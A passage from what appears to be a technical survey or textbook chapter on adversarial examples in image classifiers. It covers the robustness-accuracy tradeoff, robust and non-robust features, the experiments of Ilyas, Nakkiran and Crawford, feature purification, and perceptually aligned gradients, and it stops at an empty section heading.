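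An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The shift is small compared with the natural spread of each feature and cannot change the sign of x_1, so a classifier that uses only x_1 keeps its 95% accuracy under attack. In this problem, x_1 is a robust feature and the weak features are non-robust.

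The same argument suggests why adversarial examples often fool several networks at once. Every classifier produced by standard training on such data will rely on the weak features, so a perturbation that reverses those features will mislead all of these classifiers.

### Why random noise has so little effect

Suppose the attack is replaced with random noise between −0.06 and +0.06 in every feature. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation of about 0.035, but positive and negative changes mostly cancel in the average, which typically shifts by only 0.0003. The attack shifts it by 0.06, more than 170 times as far. The classifier that averages the weak features stays about 99.9% accurate on noisy data, so training on such noise would barely change its weights.

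Independent noise moves a linear score in proportion to the l_2 norm of the weights, whereas an l_infinity attack moves it in proportion to their l_1 norm. For a score that averages 10,000 features, the l_2 norm is 0.01 and the l_1 norm is 1. The gap widens as the number of features grows.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST networks with FGSM, a weak attack, at ε = 0.25. Adversarial training cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size instead gave little or no protection. The error rate was 86.2% when every pixel moved by the full amount in a random direction, and 90.4% when the changes were uniformly distributed.

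### The cap on robust accuracy

A cleverer classifier might combine x_1 with the weak features and do well both with and without an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier has a clean error rate of at most r, its robust accuracy under an l_infinity attack with ε ≥ 2η is at most

r · c / (1 − c)

With c = 0.95, the multiplier c/(1 − c) is 19:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
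|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

The proof relies on a single attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. This turns their distribution into exactly that of the other class and leaves x_1 alone. Let A be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs for which x_1 is right, and B its error rate on clean inputs for which x_1 is wrong, both averaged over the two labels. The clean error rate is then

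cA + (1 − c)B ≤ r

Consider an attacked input for which x_1 is right. Its weak features now indicate −y while x_1 indicates y, so it has the same distribution as a clean input of class −y for which x_1 is wrong. The classifier gives the original label y with probability B, because on the clean input that answer would be an error. If x_1 is wrong to begin with, the attacked input looks like an ordinary member of class −y, and the classifier answers y with probability A. Accuracy under this attack is therefore

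cB + (1 − c)A

Since c is at least one half, this is at most c/(1 − c) times the clean error rate, which gives the bound. The classifier cannot distinguish an attacked input of one class from an unusual clean input of the other, so it must misclassify one of them.

The classifier that uses only x_1 reaches the cap at a clean accuracy of 95%. The cap falls to zero as clean accuracy approaches 100%.

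### Training with and without the adversary

The cap describes what is possible, but not which classifier training will produce. Tsipras and colleagues worked this out for soft-margin support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty on the squared l_2 length of the weights. The result requires η ≥ 4/√d, which is 0.04 for 10,000 features, and c ≤ 0.975. It also assumes that the penalty's strength is set so that the weights have an l_2 length of 1.

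Standard training then produces a classifier with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η. Because the weak features are interchangeable and the loss is convex, the best solution gives them all the same weight. They therefore act as one feature, their sum divided by √d, with a mean of at least 4y and a standard deviation of 1. If this combined feature had a weight below 1/√2, the loss on inputs where x_1 is wrong would be so high that the classifier would do better to ignore x_1 altogether. The combined feature therefore decides almost every prediction, and the attack flips the sign of its mean.

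Adversarial training changes the hinge loss to max(0, 1 − margin + ε‖w‖_1). A unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the margin on average but raises the penalty term by ε, which is at least 2η. Setting that weight to zero therefore lowers the loss, so the trained classifier uses only x_1. Its clean and robust accuracy both equal c for any radius below 1. The hinge loss and the figure of 0.975 were chosen for convenience, and the argument can be adapted to logistic loss.

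Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real data by training linear classifiers to separate handwritten 5s from 7s, with ε = 0.2. On the training images, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 13.7% to 76.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1%. The l_1 norm of the weights fell from 41.1 to 13.7. The published test results must contain an error, because the adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy (74.65%) is higher than its clean accuracy (70.05%).

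The weights fit the theory surprisingly well for such a simple model. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Some of the weak correlations may have been due to chance in a finite training set. A classifier given standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

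### What the theorem assumes about the data

The cap holds for every classifier, including deep networks, and for any amount of training data, so it differs from explanations that attribute the accuracy loss to too few training examples. This generality depends on strong assumptions about the data.

The most important assumption is that no robust feature is accurate enough to use alone. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their problem has no classifier that is both robust and more than 99% accurate. If x_1 were always right, a classifier could use it alone without losing accuracy. People seem to recognise most objects both accurately and robustly, which suggests that many image problems do have a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because they ignore the fragile features. They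 add that a network trained in practice may depend on fragile features even where a better solution exists.

The attack must also be strong enough to make one class's weak features look exactly like the other's. With η = 0.03 and a radius of 0.02, the average of the weak features still predicts the correct class 84% of the time under attack. At a radius of 0.01 it is correct 97.7% of the time, so it is more robust than x_1.

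The choice of norm matters just as much, because a feature that is robust in one ball may be the most fragile in another. Moving all 10,000 weak features by 0.06 takes an l_2 length of 6, while reversing x_1 takes a length just over 1. Under an l_2 attack just large enough to reverse x_1, the classifier that averages the weak features is still almost 98% accurate, and the classifier that uses only x_1 is always wrong.

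The theorem assumes that an attacked input keeps its original label, even though 10,000 of its 10,001 features now look typical of the other class. For images, this assumption is reasonable only if the weak features represent patterns that people do not notice. Experiments are needed to determine whether real images contain predictive patterns of this kind.

### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number instead of a class, and its usual loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Ribeiro and colleagues analysed adversarial training for this problem. If u is the prediction error on an unperturbed input, the worst squared error in the ball is

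(|u| + ε‖w‖_q)² = u² + 2ε|u|·‖w‖_q + ε²‖w‖_q²

This resembles the lasso and ridge regression, two standard methods. The lasso adds a multiple of the l_1 norm of the weights to the squared error and sets many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared l_2 norm and shrinks the weights without setting them to zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the weights from l_infinity adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso across a range of penalty strengths. The weights from l_2 adversarial training resembled those of ridge regression, except that they all became zero at a large enough radius.

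The middle term of the expansion multiplies the norm by the size of the prediction error, so noisier data automatically lead to a stronger penalty. This gives adversarial training a practical advantage. Ribeiro and colleagues proved an error bound for l_infinity training in which a suitable radius does not depend on the noise level, whereas a comparable guarantee for the lasso requires knowing how noisy the data are.

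When there are more features than training examples, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. For every radius up to a certain threshold, adversarial training selects the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest dual norm. Lasso and ridge regression approach such a solution only as their penalties shrink to zero.

A single training example shows why. Let the input have an l_2 length of 1 and a target of 1, and let the weights be a times the input. The worst squared error is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². If ε is below 1, the minimum is at a = 1, which fits the example perfectly. If ε is above 1, the minimum jumps to a = 0, and the prediction no longer depends on the input. Ridge regression with a penalty λ instead gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with λ.

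A linear classifier that fits the training data perfectly with small weights is robust only if the weights are small in the dual of the norm that bounds the perturbation. In simulations with 60 training examples, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the threshold radius rose as they added features, so the solution with the smallest dual norm was optimal against larger perturbations. But the solution with the smallest l_2 norm can become more vulnerable to l_infinity attacks as the number of features grows. The best training radius for an attack was also not always the radius of the attack.

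These results concern the final weights. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analysed how the weights change during training when gradient descent sees each normally distributed example once. With an l_2 ball and very many features, the error evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary regression with a ridge penalty and a learning rate that both change during training. If training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem with the final penalty strength. In ordinary regression without noise, a suitable constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the optimum, but no constant rate guarantees this in adversarial training.

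### Directions that cost nothing to defend

In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, every feature carries information about the label, so removing any of them lowers accuracy. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, studied a more flexible problem, the block feature model, in which inputs are normally distributed and features are grouped into blocks. Each block has its own variance, importance to the true labelling rule and exposure to attack. Training can also protect some blocks more than others by replacing the l_2 ball with an ellipsoid that allows larger perturbations in some directions.

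They derived the error rates exactly for the limit in which the numbers of features and training examples grow in proportion, and simulations with 1,000 features agreed well with the formulas. The error under attack is the clean error plus the boundary error. For noise-free labels, the clean error is the angle between the learned and the true weights divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 18 degrees means 10% error. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed.

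If all features are of one type and data are plentiful, adversarial training gives almost the same clean error and error under attack as standard training, whatever the training radius. The ball can change the balance between features only if some are easier to attack than others.

With one robust and one non-robust block of features, both equally useful, protecting the non-robust block more strongly raised the clean error and lowered the boundary error. The sum of the two errors did not always fall, but Tanner and colleagues derived a condition under which it does, and that condition always holds for weak enough attacks. Protecting all features equally worked well. An ordinary perturbation ball already affects the non-robust features most, because the robust ones have larger margins.

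The loss of accuracy depends on the direction of the attack relative to the true weights. When the attack concentrated on directions that are, on average, perpendicular to the true weights, a large enough training radius reduced the boundary error to zero without reducing accuracy. These directions carry no information about the label, and a classifier gives them weight only because of chance patterns in its training data. When the attack was aligned with the true weights, training against it removed useful evidence, and the error under attack fell and then rose as the training radius increased.

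## Robust and non-robust features in image data

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues assumes that the data contain many patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) concluded that real photographs contain such patterns, that standard training makes networks rely on them, and that adversarial examples can work by changing them. Later experiments reproduced their main results but also revealed adversarial examples that need a different explanation.

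### Useful and robustly useful features

The definitions are for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with each feature f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for a positive ρ, which means that it correlates with the label on clean images.
- A feature is γ-robustly useful if E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for a positive γ, where δ ranges over the ball. The correlation then survives the worst perturbation of every image.
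- A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second for every γ, including zero.

In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the reliable feature x_1 has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under an l_infinity attack with ε = 0.06. The average of the 10,000 weak features, rescaled to a variance of 1, falls from a usefulness of 0.95 to −0.95 under the same attack. Standard training does not favor x_1, because its loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the labels of clean images.

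### Training images rebuilt from a robust network

If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, then removing them from the training images should let standard training produce a robust network. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For CIFAR-10, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a common image classifier with 50 layers, adversarially in an l_2 ball of radius 0.5. Let g(x) be its representation of x in the layer just before the class scores.
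2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
3. Change the pixels of this other image by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, to bring its representation as close as possible to g(x).
4. Give the resulting image the label y.

The rebuilt image should contain the features that the robust network uses for x. If gradient descent leaves the features outside g largely unchanged, anything else in the image comes from the randomly chosen starting image and is unrelated to y. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on the rebuilt images using standard training and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with g taken from a network with standard training.

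| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l_2 radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l_2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was trained without adversarial examples, yet it is far more robust to small perturbations than the one in the first row. PGD attacks with up to 2,500 steps did not change this. The results were the same when the new and old networks had different architectures, so the rebuilt images do not merely encode one network's weights.

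Much of the robustness was still lost. In one version of the experiment, robust accuracy at radius 0.25 was 77% on the rebuilt training images, 62% on test images rebuilt the same way and 48% on ordinary test images. Some of the loss therefore comes from overfitting, and some from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Standard training can produce some robustness when the training images are rebuilt from a robust network to emphasise robust features. This result doesn't show that non-robust features are predictive on their own, so Ilyas and colleagues tested that using a training set in which only non-robust features matched the labels.

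"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) chose a target class t for each training image and used 100 steps of PGD to search for a perturbation, within an l_2 ball of radius 0.5, that made a standard network classify the image as t. The perturbed image was stored with the label t. In one version of the dataset t was random, and in another it was always the next class in the list, so cats were labeled "deer" and deer were labeled "dog". To a person, the images look unchanged and the labels look wrong.

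New networks received standard training on these images and were then tested on ordinary photographs with their true labels. The experiment's other dataset, Restricted ImageNet, groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as "dog" and "fish". The radius for this dataset was 3.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
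| Perturbed towards a random class, with that label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class, with that label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the training images labeled "cat" were pictures of birds with perturbations too faint for people to notice. A network that had learned only the visible content would classify an ordinary cat as a "deer" and be wrong on nearly every test image. On CIFAR-10, the network gave the true label for 43.7% of the test images and the next class for only 16.2%.

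When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed. The new network gave the true label for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%. Small perturbations barely change the features of a robust network, so the visible content still predicted the labels best.

The experiment may be flawed because the perturbations also shift robust features slightly towards the class t. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy when t is random. Leakage is a less likely explanation when t is the next class, because the robust features then point mainly to the wrong answer. Goh also noticed that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is too broad, because it can include a combination of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one. Ilyas and colleagues accept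 this, but reply that a network trained on such combinations would have failed on ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the idea that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks rely on the same non-robust features. They trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. This supports the idea, though five architectures is a small sample.

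### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

These experiments prove that some adversarial perturbations contain useful features, but not that all do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that do not. An ordinary targeted attack only lowers the attacked network's loss for the class t. Nakkiran's attack also keeps a group of separately trained networks on the original label y, by minimising the sum

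L(attacked network, x + δ, t) + L(average of the other networks, x + δ, y)

The perturbations fool the attacked network but hardly affect other networks. If they contained evidence for the target class t that held across the data, a new network could learn from it. In a recent repetition on CIFAR-10, networks trained on images with these perturbations reached 11.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs when the targets were random and 7.8% when the target was the next class, compared with 10% for guessing. In the same repetition, training on images with ordinary perturbations gave 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively, fairly close to the original results.

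Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples do not rely on useful features. They argue that useful non-robust features are enough to keep a network vulnerable, regardless of its other weaknesses, unless training discourages their use. They also say that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer contained nothing that a new network could use.

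Nakkiran's images also help Ilyas et al. answer another objection, which they discuss in their response to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. The objection is that the new network in the relabelling experiment may just be copying the old one, since the old network can be reconstructed from enough images that carry its labels. Nakkiran's images also carry the labels that the attacked network gives them, but a network trained on them doesn't learn anything useful for classifying ordinary photographs. Agreement with the old network is therefore not enough, and the perturbations have to contain features that generalise.

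### How often attacks use each kind

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often adversarial perturbations change features of the data and how often they exploit flaws in a single network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights. Only the first kind of perturbation should also affect these four networks.

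Their measure is the distance between the four networks' average outputs for the original image and the adversarial example, divided by the typical distance for clean images of the two classes. A value of 1 means that the outputs differ as much as they typically do between, say, an ordinary cat and an ordinary deer. A value near 0 indicates what Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples with a value below 0.10 on CIFAR-10, under a 100-step PGD attack in the l_infinity ball.

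| Radius | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Very small perturbations mostly exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly change features. Adversarial training makes this transition occur at much larger perturbation sizes. It raised the average l_infinity perturbation needed to change a feature about fourfold, from 0.013 to 0.051 (about 3/255 to 13/255).

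These shares describe only what PGD finds, so a standard network may still have bugs at 8/255. When Crawford and colleagues ran Nakkiran's attack on a standard network, the attack reached the target class for 98% of the images, so bugs are probably common even at radii where PGD rarely uses them. The measure also counts a flaw as a feature if all the networks share it.

A separate test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the adversarial examples, as they had the training images. After these changes, 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label. Only 4% of those from Nakkiran's attack did, and 86% went back to the original label.

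The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights, rather than its inputs, change slightly. Earlier researchers had suggested that SAM favours robust features, as adversarial training does. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, SAM raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and lowered the share of bugs at that radius from 64.3% to 27.8%. However, the perturbation needed to change a feature stayed at 0.013, so SAM seems to have removed bugs without making the features less fragile.

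### How robust the rebuilt images really make a network

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with rebuilt images, this time testing the networks in the l_infinity ball.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 3/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from the robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
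| Standard, images rebuilt from a standard network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Under the same attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 61.6%, and a network with standard training on the rebuilt images had 2.0%. The difference shows how much robustness failed to transfer through the rebuilt images. It is described as a drop in robust accuracy, but neither network lost that amount.

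The 2.0% accuracy at 8/255 does not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who used l_2 radii of at most 0.5, because perturbations at 8/255 can reach an l_2 length of 1.74. At 3/255, where the l_2 length is at most 0.65, standard training on the rebuilt images still gave 42.2%. This training produces real robustness, but only to small perturbations. At 8/255, it does no better than training on images rebuilt from a standard network.

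*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had used this gap to argue that robust features alone do not make a network robust. If that were right, attacks on the network trained on the rebuilt images should mostly exploit something other than features. Crawford and colleagues found that the attacks mostly did exploit features. At a perturbation bound of 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful adversarial examples fell below 0.10 on their measure. They concluded that the network had learned non-robust features from images that were supposed to contain none.

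As a check, Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the images a second time, from the representation of the network trained on the first rebuilt set. The new images looked like their random starting images, as images rebuilt from a standard network do. This comparison was made by eye, but it agrees with the measurements. Their explanation is that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so a training set cannot contain the robust features alone. The result weakens one of Ilyas and colleagues' conclusions, that vulnerability is a property of the dataset and not only of the training method, because a network given standard training learned non-robust features even from images built to exclude them.

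### How adversarial training reweights given features

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which each class follows a normal distribution, with opposite means and the same variances. The best classifier for clean data weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so it relies heavily on a feature with a small mean if its variance is smaller still. They proved, for small radii and a slightly relaxed version of the problem, that adversarial training in an l_2 ball leaves the learned means unchanged but replaces each variance s by

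s/2 + a + √(as + s²/4)

where a grows from zero as the radius increases. With a = 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, and the feature loses 16% of its weight. A variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137, and the feature loses 93%. The features whose values vary least are also the ones that a small perturbation disturbs most, relative to their normal range.

The features in this model are fixed, and training changes only their weights. A neural network must also learn the features, through the weights of its hidden units.

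### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, asked how the weights of a hidden unit become non-robust during standard training. They assumed that each input is a sum of a few basic patterns plus noise:

x = Mz + ξ

The d columns of M are patterns of length 1, perpendicular to one another. Each entry of z is the amount of one pattern in the input. Only about k of the d entries are non-zero, with k smaller than √d, and each non-zero entry has a size between 1/√k and 1. The label is the sign of w*·z, where the entries of w* all have similar sizes, so every pattern matters about equally. The network has one layer of hidden ReLU units, which output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold.

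After standard training, many hidden units each contain one main pattern and a tiny amount of nearly all the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call this remainder a dense mixture. It builds up because each step of gradient descent adds a direction that correlates with the label on average, and every pattern correlates a little with the label.

A dense mixture has almost no effect on a unit's response to clean inputs. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, an input contains 25 of them with a strength of 0.2 each, and a unit's weights include 0.002 of every pattern. The 25 contributions of ±0.0004 mostly cancel, leaving about 0.002. A perturbation with an l_2 length of 0.2, spread evenly over all 10,000 patterns, changes each pattern by only 0.002, but its contributions all have the same sign and add up to 0.04, 20 times as much. Because the other units contain similar mixtures, the same perturbation changes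 their responses too.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that standard training on such data produces a network with close to 100% clean accuracy but close to zero robust accuracy at an l_2 radius of about 1/√k. This holds even with unlimited training data, so overfitting is not the cause. The perturbation that causes the errors points along Mw* or directly against it, depending on the label. It does not depend on the network's random starting weights, which explains why it transfers to other networks. Without noise, the sign of the input's component along Mw* is the label, so this direction is a useful, non-robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

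From this starting point, adversarial training with a single-step attack removes the dense mixtures and brings robust accuracy close to 100% against every perturbation of the same radius. This requires thresholds, which let a purified unit filter out any amount of its pattern below about half of 1/√k, because real patterns are always stronger than that. A linear classifier has no thresholds, and perturbations of length around 1/√d make it misclassify these data. With the numbers above, that is about 0.01 instead of 0.2.

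Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that adversarial training cleans a small part of each existing feature, rather than learning new robust features or discarding old ones. They looked for the same pattern in AlexNet and a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. For most units, the weights after standard training had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.8 with the weights after adversarial training, and at most about 0.2 with the random starting weights.

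Adversarial training started from the weights that standard training had produced, which makes similar final weights more likely and so weakens this evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li chose this design because two networks trained from scratch are hard to compare unit by unit. A cosine of 0.8 also means that 36% of a vector's squared length lies in other directions, which is more than a small correction.

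### Weak dense features and strong sparse ones

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, used different data, in which robust and non-robust features are separate. Each input consists of P patches. A few patches contain the robust feature u_y of the class y with large strength α, like the ears of a cat. The rest contain a non-robust feature v_y with small strength β, like faint texture in the background. Noise covers every patch, and the features are perpendicular to one another. The radius ε is about the size of β, so an attacker can replace v_y with another class's non-robust feature but cannot erase u_y.

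Some networks classify such data perfectly using only robust features, and others do so using only non-robust ones. Which solution training reaches depends on which feature grows faster. Li and Li's network is a small convolutional network whose units respond to weak inputs with the cube of the input. While the weights are small, a unit's weight A on the robust feature and its weight B on the non-robust feature therefore grow at rates proportional to

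A² · (sum of α³ over the robust patches) and B² · (sum of β³ over the non-robust patches)

The theory assumes that the second sum, for the non-robust feature, is much larger. In Li and Li's simulation, one robust patch had a strength of 2 and 15 non-robust patches had a strength of 1, so the sums were 8 for the robust feature and 15 for the non-robust one. The network therefore learns the non-robust feature first. Once it can classify the training data correctly with that feature, the loss is close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes, so the network never properly learns the robust feature.

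Adversarial training begins the same way. But as B grows, the attack on the non-robust patches becomes more effective, until it cancels them and B stops growing. The robust patch keeps at least 1 − ε/α of its strength (40% in the simulation, where ε was 1.2). The loss on perturbed inputs remains high, so A continues to grow and eventually overtakes B. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then rose.

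Li and Li proved that for large inputs, with high probability, standard training leads to a clean error near zero and a robust error near 100%, while adversarial training leads to a robust error near zero. The proof covers a single-step attack on networks with one hidden layer. They name deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD as the next problems to solve.

Li and Li also tracked how networks learned both kinds of feature on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Standard training mainly learned the non-robust features, while adversarial training suppressed them and strengthened the robust ones. The test is partly circular, because they defined the two kinds of feature by reconstructing images from standard and adversarially trained networks.

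### Where the two theories differ

In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, a standard network has already learned most of each robust feature and only needs impurities removed from them, while in Li and Li's theory it has barely begun to learn the robust features. Crawford and colleagues' rebuilt images fit Allen-Zhu and Li's theory somewhat better, because they suggest that robust and non-robust features cannot be fully separated in real images. Both mechanisms could operate in the same network.

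Neither theory explains why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In both, the data contain robust evidence that almost always indicates the correct label, so a network can give up the non-robust features without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe a problem in which standard training finds a fragile classifier although a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

Real networks may also be too small to represent all the robust features in their training images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* counts the CIFAR-10 training images that 60 robustly trained networks of the same architecture all misclassified, each at its most robust epoch. Out of 50,000 images, there were 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 and 1,559 for the much larger WideResNet-34-10. The paper extends the theory of feature learning to a network that cannot represent one of two robust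 features. On images that contain only that feature, the network can lower its loss only by memorising their noise, and the memorised noise eventually outweighs the robust feature that it did learn. On this account, one cause of robust overfitting is the presence of robust features that the network cannot represent, and a larger network can leave fewer of them.

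## What the learned features look like

Theories of robust and non-robust features do not specify what a trained network's features look like. One way to find out is to display the input gradient as a picture, with one value for each pixel value of the image. The gradient shows which pixels would affect the loss most if changed slightly. In a neural network it differs from image to image, unlike the weights of a linear classifier.

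Tsipras and colleagues made such pictures for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. For the colour images, they processed the gradients only by clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. The gradients of networks with standard training looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and the outlines of objects. Researchers call the latter perceptually aligned. Tsipras and colleagues reasoned that a network trained to ignore the changes that people ignore should respond to the same things as people. They described these experiments as "only exploratory".

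### Drawing an object by raising a class score

A gradient shows only the effect of a very small change. To see the effect of a large one, Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with a much larger radius than in training (on CIFAR-10, an l_2 radius of 4.7 instead of 0.314). With a standard network, the resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals, while with an adversarially trained one they often looked like members of another class. This is also evidence against gradient masking, since the adversarially trained network's gradients lead to images that resemble other classes.

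Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this into a way of generating images. For a class y, they fitted a normal distribution to the training images of that class and drew a random starting image x_0 from it. They then used PGD to look for

the x′ with the lowest L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x_0‖_2 ≤ ε

This is a targeted attack with a very large radius. The ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, was trained with a radius of 3, while the synthesis used 60 steps of length 1 within a radius of 40. A perturbation of length 40, if spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 26 on the 0–255 scale.

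The generated images showed recognisable objects from many of the 1,000 classes. Earlier attempts with standard networks had needed extra penalties or a separate model of natural images to avoid producing noise. The same method could fill in missing patches and turn images of apples into images of oranges. Raising one activation in the last representation, instead of a class score, added grass or sky to a chosen region.

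The generated images did better than BigGAN's, a leading image generator at the time, on one common measure of image quality and worse on another. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and finds many different classes among them. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained classifier's images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN's and 331.9 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The adversarially trained classifier's images scored 36.0 and BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so produce the confident labels that raise the Inception Score.

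In the experiment, PGD follows the directions that raise the class score most steeply. In a standard network, those directions look like noise, so the score can rise without any visible sign of the class. In an adversarially trained network, they contain visible parts of the object, so those parts must be among the features that determine the score. Later work put these gradients to practical use. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), for example, reports that a robust classifier steers an image generator better than a standard one does, using the same random seeds and class labels for both.

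### Aligned gradients without adversarial training

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier robust without adversarial examples. It averages the network's outputs over many copies of the input, each with different random noise. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) applied it to an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on images with added noise of standard deviation 0.5, half the range of a pixel value. They then used PGD with a radius of 40 to raise class scores, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step.

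The images resembled the target classes, much like those from adversarially trained networks, so aligned gradients are not unique to adversarial training. However, the images often lacked overall coherence. A picture of a solar dish, for instance, contained several overlapping dishes. PGD tended to scatter parts of the object over the image at a noise level of 0.25 and to produce a single object at 1.0.

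### Aligned gradients with little robustness

Aligned gradients also appear in networks that are not very robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with several l_infinity radii and tested the resulting networks with ten-step PGD.

| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 4/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
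|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Even in a network trained at a radius of 1/255, the gradients followed the objects, and attacks with a radius of 32/255 often produced images that resembled another class, such as a dog in place of a cat. This network has almost no robustness at 8/255, but at 4/255 it classifies a third of the images correctly, while the standard network fails on nearly all of them. A little robustness is apparently enough to produce aligned gradients. *MAGIC* (2022) relies on this to generate images with a classifier trained at a small radius, which keeps the classifier's clean accuracy high.

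Aggarwal and colleagues judged the gradients by eye and also with a numerical test. They trained networks to classify photographs of birds and used heat maps from these networks to draw a box around each bird. The box overlapped sufficiently with the correct one in 60.4% of photographs for standard training, 77.9% for the smallest training radius, and 69.9% for the largest of the three radii, which was four times the smallest, so the heat maps did not keep improving as robustness increased.

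### Training for aligned gradients alone

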